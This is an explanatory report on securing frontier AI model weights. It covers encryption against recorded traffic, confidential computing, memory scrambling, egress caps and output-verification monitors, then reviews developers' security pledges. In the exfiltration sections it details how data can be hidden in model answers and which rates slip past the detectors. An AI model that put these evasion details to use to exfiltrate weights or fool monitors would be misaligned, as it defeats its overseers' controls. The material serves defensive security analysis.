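| Checking that the file is unaltered | SHA-384 | SHA-384 or SHA-512 | He may be able to substitute a different file with the same hash |

This is an inference, and Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA's guidance does not describe any current algorithm as broken or weakened. The agency allows RSA with larger, 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet upgrade. A security executive quoted in gHale's *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) said that nobody had broken RSA. She was speaking before the companies' joint statement, which neither confirms nor contradicts her.

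AI has made some progress against AES too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an improved attack, found with Mythos Preview in July, on a deliberately shortened version of the cipher. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) explains that the attack covers 7 of the 10 rounds of scrambling in AES-128 and needs 2¹⁰⁵ pieces of text that the attacker chooses himself. The example weight file contains

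2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 16 bytes per block = 125,000,000,000 blocks, or about 2³⁷.

The attack would need roughly 2⁶⁸ times as much data as that, and someone who records a transfer can't choose any of it. AES-256 also has 14 rounds. This result therefore has no practical effect on weights encrypted with AES-256.

### Recording now and decrypting later

An attacker who cannot yet decrypt a transfer can still tap the line between two data centres, save the traffic and wait for a method that works. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later", and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the NSA as saying that adversaries are already doing it.

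If the attacker later learns to break the key exchange, he can work out the session key from the recorded messages and remove the outer layer of encryption. He still needs the data key to decrypt the file itself, which the developer encrypted in step 1. Many systems would send that key over another connection protected in the same way, and if he recorded that connection too, he can read the weights.

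A developer can block this attack without waiting for new standards. It could carry a single master key by hand to a hardware module in the partner's data centre, then use that key with AES to encrypt the data key of every later model. Even someone who recorded all the traffic would then have no key exchange they could break to get the weights. The difficulty is organisational, since somebody has to deliver and replace these keys at every site.

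For ordinary connections, the quickest improvement is *hybrid* key exchange, which derives the session key from two secrets, one agreed by a conventional method and the other by a post-quantum method. An attacker has to break both, so the hybrid stays safe if either the undisclosed weaknesses turn out to be serious or the doubts about lattices prove justified, but not if both happen. According to iTnews, this method requires TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web connections, and cloud providers are already rolling it out. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* reports that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, says post-quantum encryption already protects 73% of the human traffic that reaches its network. That shows the method works at scale, but the figure covers web browsing, not bulk transfers between data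 centres.

Both ends of a connection have to support the new methods, so OpenAI and Anthropic can't protect every transfer by upgrading only their own systems. Otto quotes the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advising organisations to find out what their cloud providers plan to do. Google's internal target for its switchover is 2029, about two years after Anthropic's. A company can upgrade its most important connections first, so transfers between Google and Anthropic may already use hybrid key exchange, but the companies' overall deadlines don't show whether they do.

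Government systems will take longer to move to quantum-resistant methods. New purchases for US national security systems must use these methods from 1 January 2027, but the deadline for existing equipment is later. Matishak and Martin report that a June 2026 executive order gives agencies until 2035 to finish, but requires the most important systems to switch by 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for signatures. Otto gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole transition.

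### Do old weights still matter?

Model weights lose value faster than most secrets that a thief might record in encrypted form to decrypt later. A diplomatic cable or a medical record may be sensitive for decades, while a frontier model may have a better successor within months. If the computing power used to train frontier models keeps growing fivefold a year, a model that a thief decrypts after two years will have been trained with about 1/25 of the computing power of the newest one, and a model decrypted after five years with about 1/3,125.

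A recording is harmful only if the attacker can decrypt it while the weights are still useful to him. Suppose a developer stops using vulnerable key exchange in the middle of 2027 and its weights stay valuable for two years. An attacker who breaks the old method in 2028 could read some weights that are still valuable, but one who breaks it after the middle of 2029 would be too late. Experts quoted by Matishak and Martin consider quantum computers years away from use outside research laboratories, so if quantum computers were the only danger, recorded weights would be a fairly minor worry.

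The December disclosures make that less reassuring, because an attack based on a mathematical weakness might come sooner than a quantum computer. OpenAI and Anthropic also note that foreign laboratories are doing this research too, and could find the same weaknesses and keep them secret. The two companies decided to shorten a migration from several years to months, which suggests that they take this possibility seriously, although they also have customer data and much else to protect besides weights.

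Two years may also be too short an estimate. Some of the legacy models in Anthropic's February inventory still required ASL-3 protections, even though they were less capable than its best model at the time. A model that can help somebody build a weapon does not lose that ability when a better one appears. A thief may gain less by stealing it, though, since he would have little reason to decrypt an old private model if he could download an equally capable one. Old weights might still help him study how their developer trains models or look for weaknesses that newer models share.

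The attackers able to tap the lines between data centres are mainly state intelligence services, a narrower group than for most thefts. They would have to store large amounts of traffic without knowing whether they could ever read it, so a state that wants a current model has more reason to target an employee's account or a careless partner.

For a developer, a break in digital signatures could be more urgent than a break in key exchange. An attacker could use it immediately, although it would not expose traffic recorded earlier. The hardware security keys that protect employees' logins commonly rely on elliptic-curve signatures, as do many of the certificates that servers use to prove their identity. Someone who could forge those signatures might log in as an approved employee and request the newest weights.

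## What protects the weights once they are decrypted to run the model?

Encrypting the weights at rest and in transit leaves a gap, because a server that runs the model has to keep them readable in memory. (Mathematicians have found ways to compute on encrypted data, but these are far too slow for a large model.)

The weights also stay exposed for a long time. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that a server copies the weights into GPU memory once, when it starts, and leaves them there unchanged through what may be millions of requests. Common serving software places them in large unbroken blocks for speed, so anyone who obtained a raw copy of the memory would find the model neatly arranged.

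On an ordinary server, the operating system can read all of the main memory. So can the hypervisor, the program that lets several customers share one machine. An administrator of either, or an intruder with an administrator's rights, can therefore read the weights on their way to the GPU. If the machine belongs to a cloud provider, some of those administrators work for the provider.

### Confidential computing, step by step

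Confidential computing takes the machine's operator off the list of people who can read the weights. The processor sets aside part of its memory, encrypts it with a key that stays inside the chip, and blocks access from outside, even by the hypervisor. Intel and AMD build this into server processors, and Nvidia has added a matching mode to its recent GPUs. A typical system brings the weights into protected memory like this:

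1. The server starts a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer walled off from the rest of the server. It contains the software that will run the model, but no weights and no key.
2. The processor computes a hash of that software as it loads. Engineers call this *measuring* the software, and changing a single line produces a different hash.
3. The processor signs the measurement with a private key that the manufacturer can vouch for. The GPU signs a similar report about itself. These signed reports are the attestation.
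4. The developer's key service checks that the signatures trace back to the manufacturers, that the reports are fresh, and that the hash is on a list of approved software.
5. If everything matches, the service sends the data key in a form that only this protected machine can open.
6. The machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link.

Suppose a cloud administrator alters the serving software so that it saves a copy of the weights. The hash changes in step 2, and the key service withholds the key in step 4. If he leaves the software alone and copies the machine's main memory instead, he gets encrypted data. An ordinary key service checks who is asking for a key, while this one also checks what software will receive it. (The same reports could help convince a customer or an auditor.)

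### What the developer still has to trust

Attestation identifies the software that started, but it can't show that the software has no flaws. An attacker who exploits a zero-day in the approved program can read the decrypted weights in protected memory. An insider who can add his own program to the approved list can read them too, so the developer still needs careful code review.

The developer must also trust the chip maker, since every check in step 4 relies on the manufacturer's assurances. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a research agenda that draws on more than 20 leaders and experts, notes that the hardware vendor controls the keys by default. It adds that even the most advanced systems depend on dozens of components, any one of which can expose the weights if compromised, and that the technology was not built to withstand sustained attacks by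 highly capable adversaries.

Decrypted weights are particularly vulnerable to an attacker with physical access to the hardware. According to Jain and colleagues, Nvidia's confidential mode controls which code may read the GPU's memory but leaves the contents unencrypted, because decrypting them on every access would be too slow. Someone who could bypass those controls by probing the hardware directly might be able to read the weights. Researchers have also repeatedly published weaknesses in the protected environments on processors, some of which let a person with physical access to a server extract the keys that sign its attestation reports. An attacker with those keys could forge a report and get the key service to release the data key to an unprotected machine.

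Large models are harder to protect because they run on many chips at once. Nvidia's largest protected domain covers one rack of equipment, so traffic between racks falls outside it. Protection is also incomplete if any machine running the model does not support it.

Confidential computing is therefore a strong defence against a curious administrator or an intruder who has taken over the host, but a much weaker one against a state that can get into the data centre. It also hides the machine's memory from the developer's security team, who may need to inspect it after an attack. Gekker and colleagues list this among the barriers to wider use and say the gap between demonstrations and production systems is substantial. They report that OpenAI is working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to close that gap.

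### How much it slows a model down

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work on one physical server with confidential mode on and off. With confidential mode on, a well-configured system completed about 1–3% less work in a given time. Standard software without that configuration completed 30–40% less. Both authors work at Confidential.ai, a vendor with a commercial interest in the lower figure.

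*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports losses between those extremes and attributes them to the protected link between the processor and the GPU. The GPU itself runs at almost exactly its normal speed, but the link handles transfers one after another, while ordinary serving software saves time by overlapping them. A faster GPU finishes its calculations sooner and so spends a larger share of its time waiting for transfers.

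| Hardware and software | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200, well configured | About 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Nvidia B200, standard software | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000, standard software | About 10% | *The Serialized Bridge* |
| Nvidia B300, standard software | About 26% | *The Serialized Bridge* |

The attestation steps have almost no overhead by comparison. *EnclaveX* (2026), which describes a system that adds attestation to a confidential virtual machine, found no further slowdown when the model ran.

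A developer that loses 3% of its throughput needs about 3% more machines to serve the same customers (1 ÷ 0.97 = 1.03). A 26% loss requires about 35% more (1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35), which would be very expensive for a company short of chips. If the low figure holds outside a vendor's tests, cost is no longer a good reason to go without confidential computing, though adopting it still takes engineering work.

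### Scrambling the layout of memory

CloakLM, software that Jain and colleagues built, is designed to protect weights while they sit unencrypted in GPU memory. It loads the model's layers in random order and scatters their pieces across the GPU's physical memory, and it can reshuffle them later. The numbers remain readable, but a raw copy is jumbled like a shredded document. The serving software keeps a map of the pieces and runs the model as usual. CloakLM also fills idle capacity on the link to the GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone trying to copy memory over it. In the researchers' test, copying 48 gigabytes took more than eight minutes instead of 45 seconds.

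In tests of CloakLM, researchers tried to rebuild models from copied memory. Without CloakLM, they recovered up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours. With it, they could not recover even 64 megabytes in the same time, although they assumed an attacker who knew the model's architecture and had a correct answer to test against.

The reported delays are small. The researchers measured no slowdown in answering requests, apart from a pause of 1.5 to 3 seconds whenever the system reshuffles memory. Loading took 9.1 seconds longer for a model with 8 billion parameters and 35.5 seconds longer for one with 30 billion. They put this at about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, which fits those numbers only if each parameter takes one byte. If the pattern continued, a trillion-parameter model would take almost 20 minutes longer to load, though a real one would load over many links at once.

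CloakLM assumes that the host's operating system, hypervisor and drivers are all trustworthy, so unlike confidential computing, it doesn't keep out the host's administrator. An intruder who can read the map can put the pieces back in order. The researchers say they aim to make theft harder and don't promise secrecy. Their test attacker tried different orderings of the pieces, and a cleverer one might do better. Scrambling deserves little confidence on its own, but it could supplement confidential computing because it covers the memory that Nvidia's confidential mode leaves unencrypted.

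### A sealed module for the whole model

Gekker and colleagues propose new hardware, a *secure weight module*, that would store the weights and do all the computation inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. The device would take in text and return answers, but it would have no command for reading the weights. It resembles the hardware security module that guards a master key, but that module handles a few dozen bytes with a fairly simple chip, whereas a secure weight module would need to contain what amounts to a full GPU.

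In this design, the module writes the weights once into a dedicated store. Fixed pathways connect that store to a separate area for users' text and intermediate results, but no weight data can flow into that area. The module has no operating system, hypervisor or drivers, so an attacker has far fewer components to target. An independent monitor checks that the chip performs only valid operations. If somebody tries to open the case, the module erases its secrets.

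Nobody has built such a module. The agenda estimates that a complete one is several years from production and suggests a target slowdown of less than 10%. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years to develop. A two-terabyte model is also too big for any single GPU available today, so several modules would have to exchange data securely. Every answer also leaks a little information about the weights that produced it, and researchers have not yet worked out how much a module could safely leak.

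Three of the agenda's authors work at Irregular, a security company, and they disclose that the company sells services matching several of the agenda's recommendations. Their examples do not include the weight module. The experts behind the agenda ranked the module eighth in importance and confidential computing fourth.

### Limiting how much data can leave

An attacker who manages to read the weights still has to get them out, and an egress limit slows this down however he got in. The two-terabyte example file, which takes about 4.4 hours to send at 1 gigabit per second, takes 100 times as long at 10 megabits per second:

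16,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000 bits per second = 1,600,000 seconds, or about 18.5 days.

That gives a security team more than two weeks to notice. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* shows that compression shortens these times, so a cap needs a safety margin. The developer also has to enforce the cap on equipment separate from the server, because an intruder who controls the server could lift a limit set there.

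Anthropic's published controls include egress limits, but a tight limit is hard to keep on a system that serves the public. Suppose 10 million people each receive 30 kilobytes of text a day, roughly 5,000 words. The total is 300 gigabytes a day, or an average of 28 megabits per second. A cap of 10 megabits per second would block almost two-thirds of that text. Raising the cap just enough to let it all through would also let a thief take out two terabytes in less than seven days, if the thief could use the whole allowance. The real cap would have to be higher, because demand peaks at certain hours, and images and audio take up far more space than text.

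*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends a further rule that every message leaving a serving machine must be a response to an incoming request. This blocks a direct upload of the weight file, but a thief can still send requests and hide pieces of the weights in the responses.

### Checking the answers for hidden data

The same paper, from November 2025, proposes a way to detect this. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving software then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a *seed*. Given the same question and seed, the same model should give almost exactly the same answer every time, so a server that hides data in an answer has to pick different tokens from those the seed would produce.

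The defender logs every question, answer and seed. A separate verification server takes a random sample from the log, runs a trusted copy of the model, and compares each token sent with the token the seed should have produced. This takes less computation than answering the question again, because a model can process a finished answer in one pass instead of producing it token by token. The sample can be small. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, checking 460 randomly chosen answers gives a 99% chance of including at least one that does.

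Uncompromised servers also produce mismatches, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group their sums, and this can change the choice between two nearly tied tokens. The 2025 method therefore estimates how likely rounding is to explain each token. It labels a token dangerous only if rounding is a very unlikely explanation and the token was not among the model's top few choices.

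On one 30-billion-parameter model, this check limited a thief to hiding less than 0.5% of the information he could otherwise have sent, making the theft at least 200 times slower. In the paper's example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about a day without the check and more than 200 days with it. The 0.5% figure is an upper limit on what he could send without being flagged, so it doesn't measure how often the check would catch him. The paper's abstract gives the false-alarm rate as less than 1%, but its list of contributions gives it as 0.01%.

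The guarantee also rests on several assumptions:

- The attacker has not taken over the verification server as well.
- The log is complete, and he can't alter it.
- He can't predict which answers the defender will check.
- He can't choose the seeds. Developers would have to stop customers from setting their own, which OpenAI's service allowed when the researchers tested it.
- He can't send information by other means, such as the timing of the answers.

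The first assumption is probably the hardest to meet, because someone skilled enough to take over the serving machines may well attack the verification server next. The paper suggests keeping that server almost entirely disconnected, which is feasible because it only needs to send out its verdicts.

### A better alarm, and what it misses

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the 2025 rule on simulated streams of 250 answers. When the attacker didn't know the seeds, the rule missed every attack and raised an alarm on every honest stream. The comparison is a little unfair, since the 2025 paper left it to developers to decide when to raise an alarm, and the later authors chose to do so at the first dangerous token. A stream of 250 answers can contain tens of thousands of tokens, so even one false alarm per 10,000 would set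 it off. (Warr, who works at Anthropic, is an author of both papers.)

Their replacement adds up evidence across answers. It keeps a score that starts at 1 and multiplies it after every answer, upwards if the answer contains a mismatch that rounding doesn't easily explain and downwards if it doesn't. Suppose that at most 10% of honest answers contain such a mismatch. At the largest step the method allows, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean one halves it. For an honest server the average multiplier is then at most

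0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 200, however long the monitoring lasts, is at most 1 in 200. Allowing for errors in estimating the 10%, the authors put the overall chance of a false alarm at no more than 1%, as long as customers' questions and the serving equipment stay similar to those used for the estimate.

This method caught every simulated attacker who didn't know the seeds, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms on honest streams. An attacker who knows the seeds can restrict himself to near-ties, where honest mismatches are common. The method always caught this attacker on one model when he hid 0.026 bits per token, but on another model it never caught him within 250 answers when he hid 0.030 bits per token.

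At that undetected rate, leaking the two-terabyte file would take about 530 trillion tokens. A service sending 300 gigabytes of text a day, at roughly four bytes per token, would need 19 years to produce that many. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,400 tokens, or a few dozen ordinary answers, so a serving machine should erase its copy of the data key as soon as it has loaded the model.

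## What have developers promised, and have they kept it?

Developers largely decide for themselves how well to protect their model weights, although laws in California, New York and the European Union have begun to limit that choice. Their promises include pledges that several companies made together to a government and frameworks that a single company writes and can change.

### The 2023 White House commitments

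In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The third commitment in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* is to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". Under that heading, the companies promised to:

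- limit access to the weights to people whose job requires it
- run a "robust insider threat detection program", consistent with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets
- store and work with the weights in "an appropriately secure environment"

"Unreleased" excludes weights that a company publishes for download, but presumably includes those of a model that customers can use only through an API. The July wording covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The September wording covered only models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Read literally, the commitment never required OpenAI to protect GPT-4, though it did cover the stronger models that came later.

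The commitment lets each company decide what "appropriately secure" means. It does not specify which attackers the defences should stop, and it does not mention encryption, egress limits or two-party approval. The standard for insider detection is whatever the company already does for its trade secrets, so a company with weak detection there could keep its promise with equally weak detection for its weights. A company could also give a thousand engineers access if it thought they all needed it.

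No one is required to check whether the companies are keeping their commitment to protect model weights. The companies promised to publish reports on their models' capabilities and limitations, but not on how they protect the weights. They intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. According to Wang and colleagues, the commitments remained in effect after the government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI.

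### What Seoul added in 2024

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Several of them had not signed the earlier White House commitments, such as xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. The signatories repeated the White House wording about weights almost exactly. They also promised to publish safety frameworks setting out what level of risk they considered intolerable and how they would keep risks below that level, for instance through "robust security controls for unreleased model weights".

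Each company still sets its own thresholds and decides which controls are robust. But once a company publishes a framework, outsiders can compare its later conduct with it, which the 2023 commitment on weights did not allow. The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, a promise with no equivalent in the White House text.

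### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

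None of the four layers, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), mentions model weights. The word "cybersecurity" appears in a list of areas in which companies will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, so it seems to refer to what a model might do to other people's computers rather than how well a company protects its own.

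The accord could still cover weight security indirectly. The companies promised to stop their models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems, and controls that do this may also keep a model out of the storage that holds its weights. They also agreed to meet to set common standards, which could cover theft. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor and no single testing method. For now, each company can therefore choose what its auditor examines. Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centres hold copies of Anthropic's models, did not sign.

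### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to introduce stricter safeguards, including safeguards against weight theft, if a model reached a specified level of dangerous capability. It also committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records how these promises changed.

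In October 2024, Anthropic stopped listing the individual controls that ASL-3 required and described the overall standard instead. This let its engineers replace a control with a better one without rewriting the policy, but made it harder for outsiders to identify a missing control. In the same update, the company dropped its commitment to protect models under the lower ASL-2 standard against distillation, because those models had not reached dangerous capability levels.

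Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 14 May 2025, narrowed the range of insiders that the ASL-3 security standard covers. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections later that month, so the earlier, stricter version never applied to a model in use.

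Anthropic gave two reasons for this change. The weapons threat that ASL-3 addresses involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and Anthropic thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably defeats a model's refusals) than through theft. It also argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. The second claim is questionable because even one employee who posted the weights online would give a very large number of people a model without safeguards, which is the outcome Anthropic says it is worried about. The risk from insiders may still be low because few of them would want to do this.

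The narrower standard does not clearly break Anthropic's 2023 White House promise. The company promised a programme to detect insider threats, and it can run one without claiming that its defences would stop a sophisticated insider.

### Plans and recommendations

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, keeps this division. The table shows the parts about weight theft.

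| If AI systems can ... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Show that theft by individuals and small teams will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely; take precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
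| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Complete ambitious research projects on security; log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats | Security roughly in line with SL4, plus controls on malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously for the first type of system, but makes no such forecast for the other two. The ASL-3 protections do not cover many of the state attackers that SL4 is meant to stop. Anthropic could therefore follow its policy while protecting a new model at roughly the ASL-3 level, even if the model needs SL4 by Anthropic's own analysis.

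The definitions in the left-hand column also matter because they determine when the stronger recommendations apply. In version 3.0, a model met the AI research threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. In version 3.4, the threshold is met only if Anthropic finds either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that the pace of progress has doubled, or will soon double, for reasons plausibly related to AI. It is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has found this hard to define. The clarification may nevertheless delay its recommendation of SL4.

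Anthropic sets its more ambitious security targets in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company describes them as public goals and "not hard commitments", and promises to grade its own progress openly. It also says it will try to avoid weakening a goal simply because it cannot reach it. The idea is that a demanding public target pushes a company harder than a modest promise it can be sure of keeping. But Anthropic can miss a target without breaking its word, provided it reports the failure. The main security goal requires only a "strong majority" of the planned improvements, so Anthropic can meet it without completing them all.

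Some firmer promises remain. Anthropic says it *will* maintain protections equal to or better than ASL-3. It must also either keep to the safeguards it describes in its Risk Reports or report noteworthy departures from them. It can therefore change how it protects weights, but it must tell the public something about any important change.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to act alone

Anthropic's reason is that the danger to the world depends on every developer, and if careful companies pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. Anthropic adds that capability thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than it had expected, that governments have moved slowly, and that one company may be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone.

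This argument has some force for weight theft. Suppose that four developers have equally capable models and that each faces an independent 10% risk of theft in a year. The chance that thieves get at least one of the models is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

If one developer cuts its own risk to 1%, the chance falls only slightly:

1 − (0.9³ × 0.99) ≈ 28%.

If all four do so, it falls to about 4%. These numbers are invented, and they probably overstate the benefit of one developer acting alone, because a thief who fails at one company can try another.

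The argument is much weaker when one developer is clearly ahead, since a thief cannot then get an equally good model elsewhere. Anthropic makes an exception for this case. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise if all relevant competitors can show strong safety measures. But "highly capable" means that the model has crossed the AI research threshold, and Anthropic itself judges whether a model has crossed it and how large its own lead is.

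Critics can also point to Anthropic's own assessment of its old policy. Anthropic reports that the binding version pushed it to develop stronger safeguards and that it could introduce ASL-3 alone at reasonable cost, which is evidence that binding promises work, at least up to that level. To show how hard the higher levels are, the company cites RAND's judgment that SL5 is "currently not possible", but it recommends SL4 to the industry. And no developer has to start improving its security if each waits for the others to do so.

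Protecting weights also serves a company's own interests better than pausing does, because preventing theft protects its lead, while pausing may lose it. Stricter security still puts the company at some competitive disadvantage by slowing its researchers down, but the company keeps much of the benefit. Anthropic's decision to put security ahead of other work in April 2026, less than two months after version 3.0, suggests that self-interest can drive large improvements without a binding promise.

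The new policy is hard to reconcile with the commitments Anthropic signed in Seoul. Anthropic agreed there that, in extreme cases, it would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, and the text made no exception for careless competitors. Anthropic could answer that each signatory chooses its own thresholds and may revise them, but on that reading a company can escape the commitment whenever it wants by changing its thresholds.

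### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, adopted broadly similar frameworks after Anthropic's. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" capability level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needs security controls that meet a corresponding standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and advises OpenAI's leadership on whether they are sufficient. The leadership makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

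The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and recommends a degree of security for each on RAND's scale. The recommendations range from roughly SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone build a weapon of mass destruction to roughly SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. When a model reaches a critical capability level, Google's own governance councils approve the response.

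OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore decide for themselves whether their security is good enough, as Anthropic does. Before Anthropic's rewrite, they had also tied some of their safeguards to competitors' behaviour. OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm that the risk had really changed and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind said its adoption of its framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic's version 3.0 brought it closer to its two main rivals on this point.

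### Scoring the White House commitments

The most systematic study of whether companies kept a promise about weights is by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on each. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, and they agreed on 363, or 76%. The whole group settled the rest by discussion.

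Wang and colleagues scored companies on their voluntary commitments, counting only information that the companies had published by 31 December 2024. The average score across all commitments was 52% in the published abstract and 53% in a longer version. The average for weight security was 17%, the lowest for any commitment. Eleven companies scored zero on it, and no company met all three indicators.

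| Company | Security practices specific to weights | Insider threat programme | Weight access limited by role | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | No | No | No | 0% |

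The 17% average comes from the table, where companies scored 8 of a possible 48 points. Elsewhere in the study the average is 22.9% (11 of 48), because the detailed tables give Palantir all three points by default on the grounds that it does not develop frontier models. By that count, only ten companies scored zero.

To earn a point, a company had to connect a practice to its own models, so general statements about cloud security did not count. Wang and colleagues gave IBM and Nvidia no points for the security services they sell, because neither clearly disclosed using them to protect its own models. OpenAI earned its point for access by describing its AccessManager service. Meta had said it intended to set up insider threat detection but offered no evidence that it had done so.

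### Does the study measure protection or disclosure?

A company can protect its weights well and say nothing about it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this objection, noting that the signatories never promised to publish their security practices and that complete openness could undermine security. They answer that each indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without harm.

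That answer is convincing for these indicators. A company that says it has an insider threat programme tells a thief almost nothing useful, and only Anthropic got a point for reporting one. Fear of helping attackers therefore doesn't explain the other companies' silence well, though they may see no advantage in publishing.

The objection still holds if the scores are read as measures of security, because a zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Google scored zero for both weight security practices and an insider threat programme, and it is hard to believe that one of the world's largest technology companies had neither.

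A point doesn't establish much either. The researchers gave Anthropic credit for controls it said it was still putting in place. The rubric also doesn't measure how strong the defences are, so a company could meet all three indicators with defences that would stop an amateur but not a criminal group. Scores sometimes depended on fine distinctions as well. Cohere said it limited access to its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools to employees who needed it, but got no point because this did not refer to weights. Google got the point for access controls, although the researchers' explanation describes those controls in equally general terms.

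The number of zeros also exaggerates the problem because at least six of the 11 companies (Cohere, IBM, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce and Stability AI) had openly published the weights of the models on which the researchers scored them. Anyone can download those weights without stealing them, and the promise covers only unreleased weights. It did apply to these companies' models before publication, and to any stronger models they kept private. Palantir and Scale AI mainly build on or support other companies' models. Wang and colleagues themselves criticise the commitments for applying the same requirements to companies in such different positions.

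OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had the most to protect, together earned 5 of 9 possible points (56%) about 17 months after they made the promise. This score is a better guide to the frontier developers than the 17% average, but there was still no public evidence for the other 4 points, even though the criteria were fairly undemanding.

The scores are old, and nobody seems to have applied the same rubric again. Anthropic would probably score 100% on weight security today. It lost only the point for access, because its policy did not specifically say that it restricted access to weights, and its 2025 report on the ASL-3 protections describes a procedure for doing so. It would still get full marks for its insider programme, even though it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the ASL-3 standard in the same month that it published the report.

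## How do the pledges compare with specified security measures?

The 2023 White House pledge contains no specified measures, which are requirements precise enough for an assessor to say whether a company meets them. This lack of specificity is separate from the pledge being voluntary. A law with the same wording would be binding, meaning that a regulator or court could penalise a company that broke it, but it would be just as vague.

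### Binding texts and precise texts

The White House pledge is neither binding nor specific. RAND's benchmarks for its five security levels list dozens of measures, but no company has to follow them. RAND describes the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and wants them to inform, rather than replace, a security team's decisions.

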